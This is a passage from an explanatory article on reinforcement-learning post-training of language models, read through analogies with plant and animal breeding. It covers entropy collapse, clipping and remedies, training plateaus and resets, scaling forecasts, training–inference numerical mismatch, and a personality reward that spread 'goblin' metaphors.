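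The two tests differ mainly in what each team put into the covariance. Yu and colleagues replaced the advantage with the actual change in each token's logit, calculated over the whole vocabulary. This change already includes the optimiser's effect, so a mismatch between AdamW and the theory cannot distort the result. But they needed the later checkpoint to measure it, so their test confirms the arithmetic that connects logits to entropy rather than forecasting entropy in advance. Jin and colleagues tested the additional assumption that advantages predict how the logits will change.

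Similarly, breeders calculate realised heritability from a response that has already happened, so it fits that response by construction. In the Illinois maize experiment, heritabilities from one period often failed to predict the response in the next.

The two teams also worked on different timescales. Jin and colleagues looked at changes between training steps, where both quantities fluctuate a lot, while Yu and colleagues had only four intervals in each run. Small errors that obscure the relation from one step to the next may average out over hundreds of steps.

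*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a third test. YSS and colleagues estimated each token's effect on entropy from its advantage, as Jin and colleagues had, but added up the estimates over the run. In four combinations of model and data, the running total tracked measured entropy, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95. This alone would be weak evidence, because two quantities that both drift upwards often correlate. But YSS and colleagues also discarded the updates that they expected to raise entropy most, which kept it under control in all four cases. When they also discarded the updates that they expected to lower entropy most, it rose sooner. The advantage therefore helps to predict the direction in which entropy changes, even if it predicts any single step poorly.

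### What makes entropy fall faster

Most of the fall in entropy comes from rewarding tokens that are already likely. The policy samples these tokens more often, so they appear in more of the successful rollouts, and each success makes them even more likely. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats per token when Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on those with negative or zero advantages.

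Clipping adds to the effect because its upper limit holds back mainly unlikely tokens. With the usual limit of 0.2, the update stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20 per cent. A rare but useful token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never grow enough to reach it. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it stops unlikely tokens from shrinking too fast.

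When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.54. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, removed each limit separately and found the same pattern, with entropy rising without the upper limit and falling without the lower one. Some of the collapse is therefore a side effect of a safeguard in the algorithm, much as inbreeding in a selection line is a side effect of the breeding programme.

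Reusing old rollouts speeds up whatever is already happening to entropy. Developers often make several updates from one batch to save time, although the policy has changed since it produced the rollouts. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch:

| Updates per batch | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
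| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

The scores are averages over five mathematics tests. Four updates per batch raised single-attempt accuracy by less than a point and lowered pass@64 by about three points. With the higher clipping limit, entropy was already rising, and extra updates made it rise faster.

Narrow training data also reduces entropy. A model trained on 616 similar problems ended with an entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.118 for one trained on about 17,000. The model trained on 616 problems had a pass@64 almost five points lower, but testing only single attempts would have missed this, because its single-attempt accuracy was slightly higher, at 45.1 per cent against 44.1.

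### Overconfidence

A model's probabilities are useful for spotting mistakes if it gives correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally did this. Jin and colleagues found that training it with GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. The same happened with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is from a different model family.

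They also rewarded or penalised entropy during training. The penalty made the overconfidence worse, and the reward made it milder. The four settings ranked in the same order for overconfidence as for entropy collapse, which makes a causal link more plausible than a single before-and-after comparison would.

Comparing average probabilities is only a partial test of calibration. It can't show whether the model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident, as a fully calibrated model would be. Still, the loss resembles a correlated response. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it gave no incentive to preserve the difference in confidence.

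### Starting with too little entropy

Supervised training can leave reinforcement learning with less variation to select from, much as inbreeding in a flock does for a breeder. Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, on 5,000 worked solutions and saved checkpoints after one to almost six passes through them. They gave each checkpoint 400 steps of reinforcement learning and repeated the whole procedure three times. The table shows the averages.

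| Passes through the examples | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint that looked best before reinforcement learning did worst during it. Shorter supervised training had a smaller advantage in a more thorough test with 128 samples per problem. In that test, pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 59.7 per cent for the checkpoint with the least supervised training and 55.3 per cent for the one with the most. By that test, reinforcement learning had made all five checkpoints worse, and the one with the most supervised training declined the most.

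Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of each answer, which also limits what can be concluded from the figures. The figures do not explain very well why the success rate fell. In one run from the most heavily trained checkpoint, pass@1 dropped from 8.5 per cent at step 50 to 2.0 per cent at step 200. By then, about 85 per cent of groups would have provided no signal, which explains why the model struggled to recover but not why pass@1 dropped. Aphale and Liu attribute the drop partly to leftover optimiser momentum and to weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights.

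Low entropy did not cause the same problem in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Longer supervised training cut its entropy from 0.399 to 0.185, yet its best pass@10 stayed between 86 and 89 per cent. This model began reinforcement learning with a success rate of at least 35 per cent, so nearly every group contained both correct and wrong answers. A policy seems most at risk when it has low entropy and rarely succeeds.

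Before reinforcement learning, even the most heavily trained Qwen checkpoint could still produce correct answers to most problems, with pass@64 between 90 and 93 per cent at every level of supervised training. During the run that collapsed, pass@10 fell from 52.7 to 17.6 per cent, then recovered to 33.1 per cent by step 400. Correct answers had become rare, but the model still produced enough of them for further training to recover some.

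The difference between rare and lost also matters in breeding. In a population of 100 flies, a gene version at 2 per cent frequency still has four copies, and selection can spread it but cannot bring it back once those copies are gone. The flies that Arnold and colleagues moved to a slower breeding cycle recovered partly through gene versions so rare that standard sequencing had not detected them.

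A softmax policy never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but it can learn from a correct answer only when it samples one. An answer with a probability of one in a billion is therefore practically lost, although some other change to the shared weights might make it likely again.

Aphale and Liu tried two fixes for the most heavily trained checkpoint, each in a single run. The first, a KL penalty, lowered its best pass@10 from 52.7 to 46.1 per cent. The second was label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary during supervised training. This raised pass@1 before reinforcement learning to 60 per cent, but the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning was only 21.4 per cent. Most of the added entropy went to tokens that could never lead to a correct program. Similarly, a breeder would not expect random mutations to replace lost gene versions.

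### Does sampling noise act like genetic drift?

An ideal update leaves the mix of correct answers unchanged, as the replicator equation did in the earlier three-answer example. Huang and colleagues treat this mix as the target of training. Real updates use a limited number of samples, so each update shifts the target slightly. Huang and colleagues argue that these random shifts gradually make the mix less varied.

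Entropy tends to fall even without a real reward. In the simplest case, a model repeatedly samples answers from itself and trains on them. Because the samples come from the current policy, each update leaves the answer probabilities unchanged on average. But random changes in those probabilities still tend to lower entropy. For example, if two answers each have a probability of 0.5, entropy is 0.693 nats. If chance moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, entropy falls to 0.673, whichever answer gains. When both outcomes are equally likely, each answer's average probability is still 0.5.

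Genetic drift works in the same way. The expected frequency of a gene variant stays constant from one generation to the next, while the expected variation shrinks. The match is exact for a very simple policy in which each update moves every answer's probability p a fraction η of the way towards the answer's share among n samples. The expected value of p(1 − p) is then multiplied by 1 − η²/n at each step. If η is 1, the sample shares become the new probabilities, and the formula is the one for drift among n gene copies.

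How fast the policy loses variation depends heavily on the step size. With eight samples, it loses an eighth of its variation per step at η = 1, but only one part in 80,000 per step at η = 0.01, or about 4 per cent over 3,000 steps. The number of rollouts alone is therefore a poor predictor of how fast such drift will be. A real model could lose variation faster or more slowly, because updates on one problem also change its answers to others.

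Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls only if entropy, as a function of the model's weights, curves downwards along the path of each possible update, a condition that real networks may not meet. To test the theory, they gave every sampled answer the same penalty. Penalising the most likely answers would normally raise entropy, but the theory predicts that rare, unusually large drops will still make it fall on average. They observed such drops. They also found that reducing noise in advantage estimates slowed entropy loss in ordinary reinforcement learning.

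Sampling noise is thus a plausible source of drift, but it is unclear how much of the loss of correct solutions it causes, because the algorithm also favours answers that are already likely. Breeders would separate the two effects with replicate lines, which here would be repeated training runs from the same model. The runs should lose different correct solutions if noise is mainly responsible, and mostly the same ones if the algorithm's bias is.

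To measure the loss of variety among correct answers, Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies before and after training. Every method they could assess reduced this number, to between 84 and almost 100 per cent of its original value. Models that kept more strategies also tended to have a higher pass@64, but this association is tentative because each method was run only once and there were at most six methods for each model size.

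### Remedies and their limits

The traditional remedy is to reward entropy directly, but it is hard to find the right size for the bonus. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus. Training remained stable with a coefficient of 0.001, but at 0.005 entropy exploded by step 40 and the model produced mostly meaningless text. An even choice between two sensible words has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while an even spread over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 11.5, so the easiest way to get a large bonus is to make nonsense likely. Each meaningless token also makes the rest of the answer harder to predict.

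Jiang and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to plausible tokens, at the points in an answer where the model was most uncertain, and aimed to keep entropy near its starting level instead of maximising it. Their method averaged 46.1 per cent accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 44.5 per cent for the ordinary bonus and 44.2 per cent without one. When the model chose its most common answer from several attempts, accuracy was 54.6 per cent with their method, 49.2 per cent with the ordinary bonus and 48.7 per cent without one.

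Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also found that entropy collapsed under plain GRPO and exploded when they added a direct entropy bonus. They instead applied a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens and ordered the training problems from easy to hard.

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies based on the covariance relation. Clip-Cov ignores updates to a small share of the tokens that do most to lower entropy, and KL-Cov penalises changes to such tokens. *Recipe*, in the documentation for the open-source training library verl, gives average scores for a 32-billion-parameter model of 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with a higher upper clipping limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the improvement over GRPO was only about two points.

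Other teams found smaller benefits. Jin and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch:

| Method | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Entropy bonus, adjusted to hold the starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
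| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Ignoring random tokens with positive advantages | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Adjusting the weight of positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

None of the remedies raised average accuracy by as much as a point, but all of them raised pass@64 by two to five points. Even the pass@64 gains are not large, since two of the five tests have only 30 problems each, and solving one more of those problems adds 0.7 points to the average. Ignoring randomly chosen tokens did nearly as well as most of the more elaborate methods, so choosing tokens by their covariance may matter less than weakening the push towards successful answers.

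Clip-Cov can also fail badly. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, it had the best average score on the smaller model, but on the larger one, accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Answers ran on until they reached the length limit, and almost none contained a final result in the required format. Nearly every rollout then failed, so the groups provided little training signal. This happened in one run, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

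Huang and colleagues proposed a narrower KL penalty that applies only to changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. The model can then move probability from wrong answers to correct ones without penalty. Breeders similarly limit how many parents come from each family, which slows the loss of variation while selection continues. A small Qwen3 model reached higher accuracy with the narrower penalty than with an ordinary KL penalty that preserved a similar variety of correct answers. Without any penalty, accuracy was higher on problems like those in training but collapsed on a much harder set.

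Too much entropy can be as damaging as too little. YSS and colleagues studied settings in which reward collapsed after about 160 to 600 steps, and in every case entropy rose sharply at the same time. They used four updates per batch and DAPO, a version of GRPO that usually has a higher upper clipping limit. Jin and colleagues had found that this combination makes entropy climb faster, so a remedy for entropy collapse may contribute to reward collapse.

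YSS and colleagues kept all four main runs stable for as long as they followed them by discarding the updates most likely to raise entropy. Without this filter, the Gemma3-4B run began to fail at around step 500. When they also discarded the updates most likely to lower entropy, the run failed at around step 250. Smaller or fewer updates cannot explain the filter's benefit, because discarding more updates made the run fail sooner.

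Keeping entropy from falling too low or rising too high can be difficult. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account, the first version of a search agent suffered entropy collapse, while the second and third had too much entropy. A higher clipping limit was not enough to stabilise the fourth. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and its entropy still fluctuated, but the swings became smaller.

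## Runs of thousands of steps: plateaus and restarts

A model can stop improving even when its entropy is controlled. In long runs, scores have levelled off or suddenly dropped, and developers have sometimes restarted progress by changing the set-up. The change that worked is a clue to why progress stopped, as it is when a selection line stalls.

### NVIDIA's prolonged training

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes an early version of the company's prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. The researchers took an existing small open reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and trained it on about 136,000 automatically scored problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The work took about 16,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

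The model usually produced 16 rollouts per prompt. To slow the loss of entropy, the researchers raised the upper clipping limit, added a small KL penalty and used a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common in the rollouts. They found that a high temperature alone only delayed entropy collapse.

Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in following instructions and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong format and so failed even simple algebra.

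Towards the end of the first stage, scores on the tests the researchers used to monitor training became unstable and began to fall. When they continued with the same settings, the score on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, dropped sharply. In other cases, scores levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference policy suddenly rose.

NVIDIA's researchers responded with a hard reset, which replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and clears the optimiser's record of past updates. After the first reset, scores rose again with the other settings unchanged. Later stages also introduced new training data, a penalty for answers that never ended, 32 rollouts per prompt and finally a longer output limit, so the first reset is the best evidence that resetting itself helps. But it changed the reference policy and the optimiser together, so either change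 could have caused the improvement.

### What a reset changes

A reset adds no variation, since each possible answer is as likely immediately afterwards as it was before. But the KL penalty falls to zero, then grows again as the policy moves away from its new reference.

For a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers, the penalty sets an exact limit on improvement. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy stops improving when the odds of a correct answer are e^(1/β) times the odds under the reference policy, because any further gain in reward would increase the penalty by at least as much.

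If β is 0.5, the odds of success can rise 7.4-fold. A model whose reference policy succeeds 10 per cent of the time can reach 45 per cent. After a reset, 45 per cent becomes the starting point, and the model can reach 86 per cent. A second reset lets it reach 98 per cent.

NVIDIA's coefficient for the divergence penalty was far smaller, at 0.0001, but the divergence adds up over the thousands of tokens in a long answer. The researchers observed that the penalty could come to dominate the loss, which training minimises, and so shrink the updates to the model.

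A reset resembles removing a restraint more than adding variation. Nitrogen fertiliser may have done the same in the Illinois maize, by allowing gene versions already in the line to have an effect. Crossing two stalled lines of mice, by contrast, was an attempt to add variation. A strong KL penalty could explain a stall, because it holds a model near its reference policy, but it should not make the model's programming score drop suddenly. Clearing the optimiser may therefore have mattered more in the Codeforces case.

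### More rollouts from a stalled checkpoint

NVIDIA later extended ProRL to 3,000 steps, by which point progress had levelled off. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from that checkpoint in two runs. One kept 16 rollouts per prompt and the other used 512. Both allowed outputs twice as long as before.

| Training after the checkpoint | Answers generated | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
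|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts, 225 steps | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts, 107 steps | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 steps | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

After a similar number of generated answers, the run with 512 rollouts was ahead by only 0.6 points in maths, 0.6 in code and 1.3 in puzzles. When Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than 10,000 test problems, after about 140 hours of training each, the average difference was a third of a percentage point. This difference was statistically significant, but the test accounted for variation among problems, not among repeated training runs.

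Repeated runs can differ by more than that. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model three times with the same method and estimated a margin of error of two percentage points on its estimated final score.

Larger groups may help because the model is more likely to sample rare correct tokens. According to Liu and colleagues' analysis, an update can lower the probability of correct tokens that the model did not sample, and this risk shrinks as the group grows. A token with a probability of 1 per cent has a 15 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, and a more than 99 per cent chance in 512.

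The result also fits the expectation from the fly experiments that wider sampling lets a run reach a higher score before it stalls. But rollouts do not act like a breeding population. If they did, Robertson's limit on the total response would be 32 times as high with 512 rollouts as with 16. Enlarging a fly line also would not restore useful gene versions it had already lost, whereas this model improved within about 100 steps. It must still have been able to produce better answers, even if rarely.

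The two runs differed in other ways too. The run with 512 rollouts per prompt used a quarter as many prompts per step but eight times as many answers, and Liu and colleagues raised its learning rate to match the larger batch. Fewer of its groups had identical rewards, so it discarded a smaller share of its answers. It trained on about 7 million answers in 107 steps, while the run with 16 rollouts trained on about 4.4 million in 535.

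Total batch size may therefore matter more than the number of rollouts per prompt. When Khatri and colleagues varied rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 with the total batch fixed, the learning curves hardly changed. A larger total batch made the model improve more slowly at first but reach a higher level. They did not try hundreds of rollouts per prompt, and Liu and colleagues tried nothing between 16 and 512, so neither study settles the question.

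The Indian education company PhysicsWallah combined both approaches. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes about 5,000 steps with groups of 8 to 16 rollouts, followed by about 700 steps with groups of 64 to 128. The average score on four sets of Indian entrance examination questions rose from 83.0 to 89.0 per cent.

When the reward levelled off, Rastogi and colleagues averaged the weights of several earlier checkpoints. This differs from crossing two stalled mouse lines because all the checkpoints came from one run and had less chance to accumulate different useful changes. They do not report separate effects for the averaging, the larger groups and the harder problems introduced alongside the larger groups. Their results therefore show that a run of this length can end well, but not which of these measures it needed.

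### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Unlike a reset, returning to an earlier checkpoint can restore variation that the policy has since lost. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, used this method on a research agent that answers questions by searching the web and examining images. Training was slow because the agent could take up to 75 turns with its tools, and from step 6 onwards, generating rollouts averaged 25 minutes per step.

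The team treated a sustained fall in entropy as a problem only when the reward stayed flat, because a model should become more certain as it learns. When this happened, the researchers returned to the checkpoint from step 20, strengthened the entropy bonus and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and the new branch scored higher on validation than the original.

Both branches started from the same checkpoint, so the original is a useful control. However, the researchers changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, and the new branch ran for only five steps. Its validation score of 42.3 per cent came from a test with a limit of 75 turns. With a limit of 50, the agent scored 35.7 per cent on the same benchmark, so the branches can be compared fairly only if both were tested with the same limit.

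The new entropy bonus may also cause problems that five steps were too few to reveal. Its coefficient was 0.005, the same value that made entropy explode by step 40 when Jiang and colleagues used it on a mathematics model. The two training methods differ, so the same failure may not occur here.

### Do early gains forecast later ones?

In the maize experiment, at least nine of 12 forecasts failed. Forecasts for reinforcement learning have done better, at least in stable runs. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods and fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

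R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, about 3.5 times as many as in NVIDIA's first prolonged run. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

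These forecasts were easier than the maize forecasts in some respects. The curve depends on the logarithm of compute, and going from 50,000 to 100,000 hours adds only one doubling to the roughly five that the fit already covered, starting from about 1,500 hours. The researchers also predicted success on the same kind of problems as those in training, using methods that had proved stable.

Early speed alone was a poor guide to which method would eventually score highest. Larger batches and longer outputs both slowed progress at first but led to higher scores later. Developers who compared methods after a short trial could therefore choose the wrong one, even if each method's curve was predictable.

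The formula also shows why a short run reveals little about the ceiling. When C is far below C_mid, the gain is approximately

(A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

Doubling both the eventual gain and C_mid^B leaves this expression unchanged. For example, take two runs with B = 1. One will eventually gain 30 points and has a C_mid of 1,000 hours, while the other will gain 60 points and has a C_mid of 2,000 hours. After 100 hours, they have gained 2.7 and 2.9 points, a difference that noise could easily hide. After 10,000 hours, they have gained 27 and 50 points.

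*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating a ceiling for this reason and uses a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The line can describe part of a run well, but it has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for a score that cannot exceed 100 per cent.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both formulas on Qwen3-14B, an open model. They fitted each formula to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost identical up to step 200. After that, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that also included programming problems followed the S-shaped curve and slowed down. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than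 for programming and planning.

A stable ceiling estimate can still be wrong. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that its estimated ceiling varied by only 1.1 per cent when the researchers left out up to 30 per cent of the latest data or a random half of all the data. But the paper warns that the true ceiling cannot be observed. In Lenski's bacteria, a curve with a ceiling fitted the early data well but consistently underestimated later fitness.

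The starting model also helps predict the result. Shen and colleagues trained models of different sizes on chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Models that were better at predicting human moves before reinforcement learning scored higher after the same amount of it. Those with more pretraining also improved faster. They found the same pattern in a language model pretrained on mathematical text for different lengths of time.

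Meta reported a similarly regular result for Muse Spark in April 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model's training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Microsoft AI's long run also kept improving for many thousands of steps. The expectation drawn from the maize forecasts therefore looks too pessimistic for stable runs tested on familiar problems.

### Does training add abilities?

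A rising score does not show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues started a dispute about this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a few attempts, but the original models caught up when given enough attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the usual interpretation that training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

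Some of the strongest recent support comes from Cheng and colleagues, who allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Training most often raised the score on one attempt but lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. The trained model was more reliable overall but could effectively no longer solve some problems that the original could. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the original model solves only occasionally, on which training can commit it to the wrong approach.

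The same study by Cheng and colleagues also contains evidence for the other side. Training Qwen3-14B on mathematics raised its pass@1 on BoxNet, a planning task, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of programming contests.

Shen and colleagues could look more closely at individual choices because chess has a limited number of legal moves. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised correct moves from nearly absent to likely, but it also reinforced wrong moves. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat even as pass@1 rose.

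*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its original abilities if developers arrange the problems suitably. The problems that most need a new approach are often those on which every rollout fails, so ordinary training gets no learning signal from them. The paper proposes testing whether the trained model can solve previously unsolved problems when given the same large number of attempts.

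Passing this test would be useful evidence but would not prove that the ability was new. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 10 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Raising its success rate to one in 1,000 increases that chance to about 64 per cent. The problem may then appear newly solvable, even though training has only made an existing solution ten times as likely.

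The same difficulty affects comparisons of strategies. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Many of these strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used 5 per cent of the time would have a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

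The maize experiment suggests that the two sides may be drawing too sharp a distinction. The High Oil line ended up with far more oil than any plant in the original field, mostly because selection combined gene versions that were probably already there.

Something similar can happen in a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and before training the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It can already take every step, but it will complete the whole solution only about once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 90 per cent, it will succeed about 35 per cent of the time.

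When a model would almost never earn a reward for a full solution at first, training has to strengthen the steps separately, on easier problems or in different combinations. Most of the direct evidence still suggests that training changes how likely a model is to produce solutions it could already reach. But those changes can extend what the model can do in practice, particularly on tasks where it rarely succeeded before. The evidence comes mainly from fairly small open models, so it may not show what much larger ones gain from longer training.

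### Numerical causes of collapse

Some late collapses result from a mismatch between two programs used in training, which is unrelated to diversity or side effects of the reward. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program, designed for speed, and calculate updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

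The difference comes from rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A language model performs many additions, and the two programs do not always do them in the same order. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, because a tiny difference can change which parts process a token.

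Most of the resulting differences are small, but they can affect training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares standard sampling software with a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match those of the training program, in an otherwise identical set-up.

In a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the standard run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26, and its score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 29 to 7 per cent. The run with matching probabilities kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.75 and an AIME score of 53 per cent.

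A smaller model trained with GRPO failed more gradually. With standard software, its reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. When the probabilities matched, the reward stayed around 0.93. The usual KL measurements looked almost normal during the first 700 steps of the failing run, so a developer relying on them would have missed the early decline.

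Small errors can cause this much harm because they are partly systematic. In the standard GRPO run, they biased the updates differently for successful and unsuccessful rollouts. An update can also improve the model when the training program computes its probabilities but not when the sampling program does. In a test of a common variant that takes its reference probabilities from the sampling program, 17.3 per cent of the measured token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantages.

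Greater numerical precision can help. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching from BF16 to FP16, a more precise 16-bit number format, virtually eliminated the mismatch. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling on its success rate rose from 52 to 61 per cent. An apparent limit of a model or training method may therefore partly reflect rounding. The 32-bit layer made little difference to that model when they combined it with their other improvements, so its benefit depends on the rest of the method.

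Researchers disagree about how the mismatch develops. *Beyond Precision* (2026) presents it as a problem that changes during training and recommends repeatedly halving the learning rate. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the mismatch from rounding error stayed roughly constant, while the mismatch from sampling with an outdated copy of the model grew as training continued. But their runs lasted only 40 steps, so they could have missed a slow increase in rounding error.

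The two sources need different remedies. Li and colleagues tested score centring, a correction that removes one kind of bias from the updates. With this correction, the model reached 46.5 per cent accuracy when the sampling program used less precise numbers, the same as in normal training, but only 12.2 per cent when the program used outdated weights.

Breeding has no close counterpart to this problem, because the animal a breeder measures is also the one that reproduces. If matching the two programs' probabilities prevents a run from collapsing after hundreds of steps, it is misleading to compare the collapse to a selection line running out of variation or becoming less fertile.

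## Regressions that the training reward did not show

A hidden regression is a loss in some ability or behaviour while the rewarded score rises or stays level, so developers can find it only by measuring something else. By contrast, a mismatch between the sampling and training programs can ruin a run, but the reward eventually falls too, so developers know that something is wrong.

### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

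OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a minor but well-documented side effect to a reward for Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, and the reward meant to encourage that style also favoured creature words.

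Investigators at OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

This looks like a correlated response. In the simplified policy described earlier, suppose a share p of answers contain a creature word, and these answers earn D more reward on average than the others. The covariance between the word and the reward is then p(1 − p)D, so p rises whenever D is positive. The reward may have depended on the word itself or on the playfulness that often came with it. The words would spread either way, but removing them from the scoring would stop the spread only if the reward depended on the words themselves.

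This kind of growth is hard to notice early. If each step raises the odds that an answer contains a creature word by 2 per cent, the share of answers containing one takes about 230 steps to grow from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and about 230 more to reach 1 in 2.

Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also spread to answers without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

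Shared weights can explain this pattern. If an update adds the same amount to a rare word's logit in every context, the word's probability grows by nearly the same factor everywhere. Breeders treat one trait in two environments as two correlated traits. The correlation was weak for mouse growth on full and restricted feed, but it seems to have been close to 1 for mentions of goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt.

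### How later models inherited the habit

OpenAI also reused some of its models' answers as examples for supervised training. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives a theory of what such reuse can do. It uses very simple models, which predict the next word from the few words before it, to get exact results.

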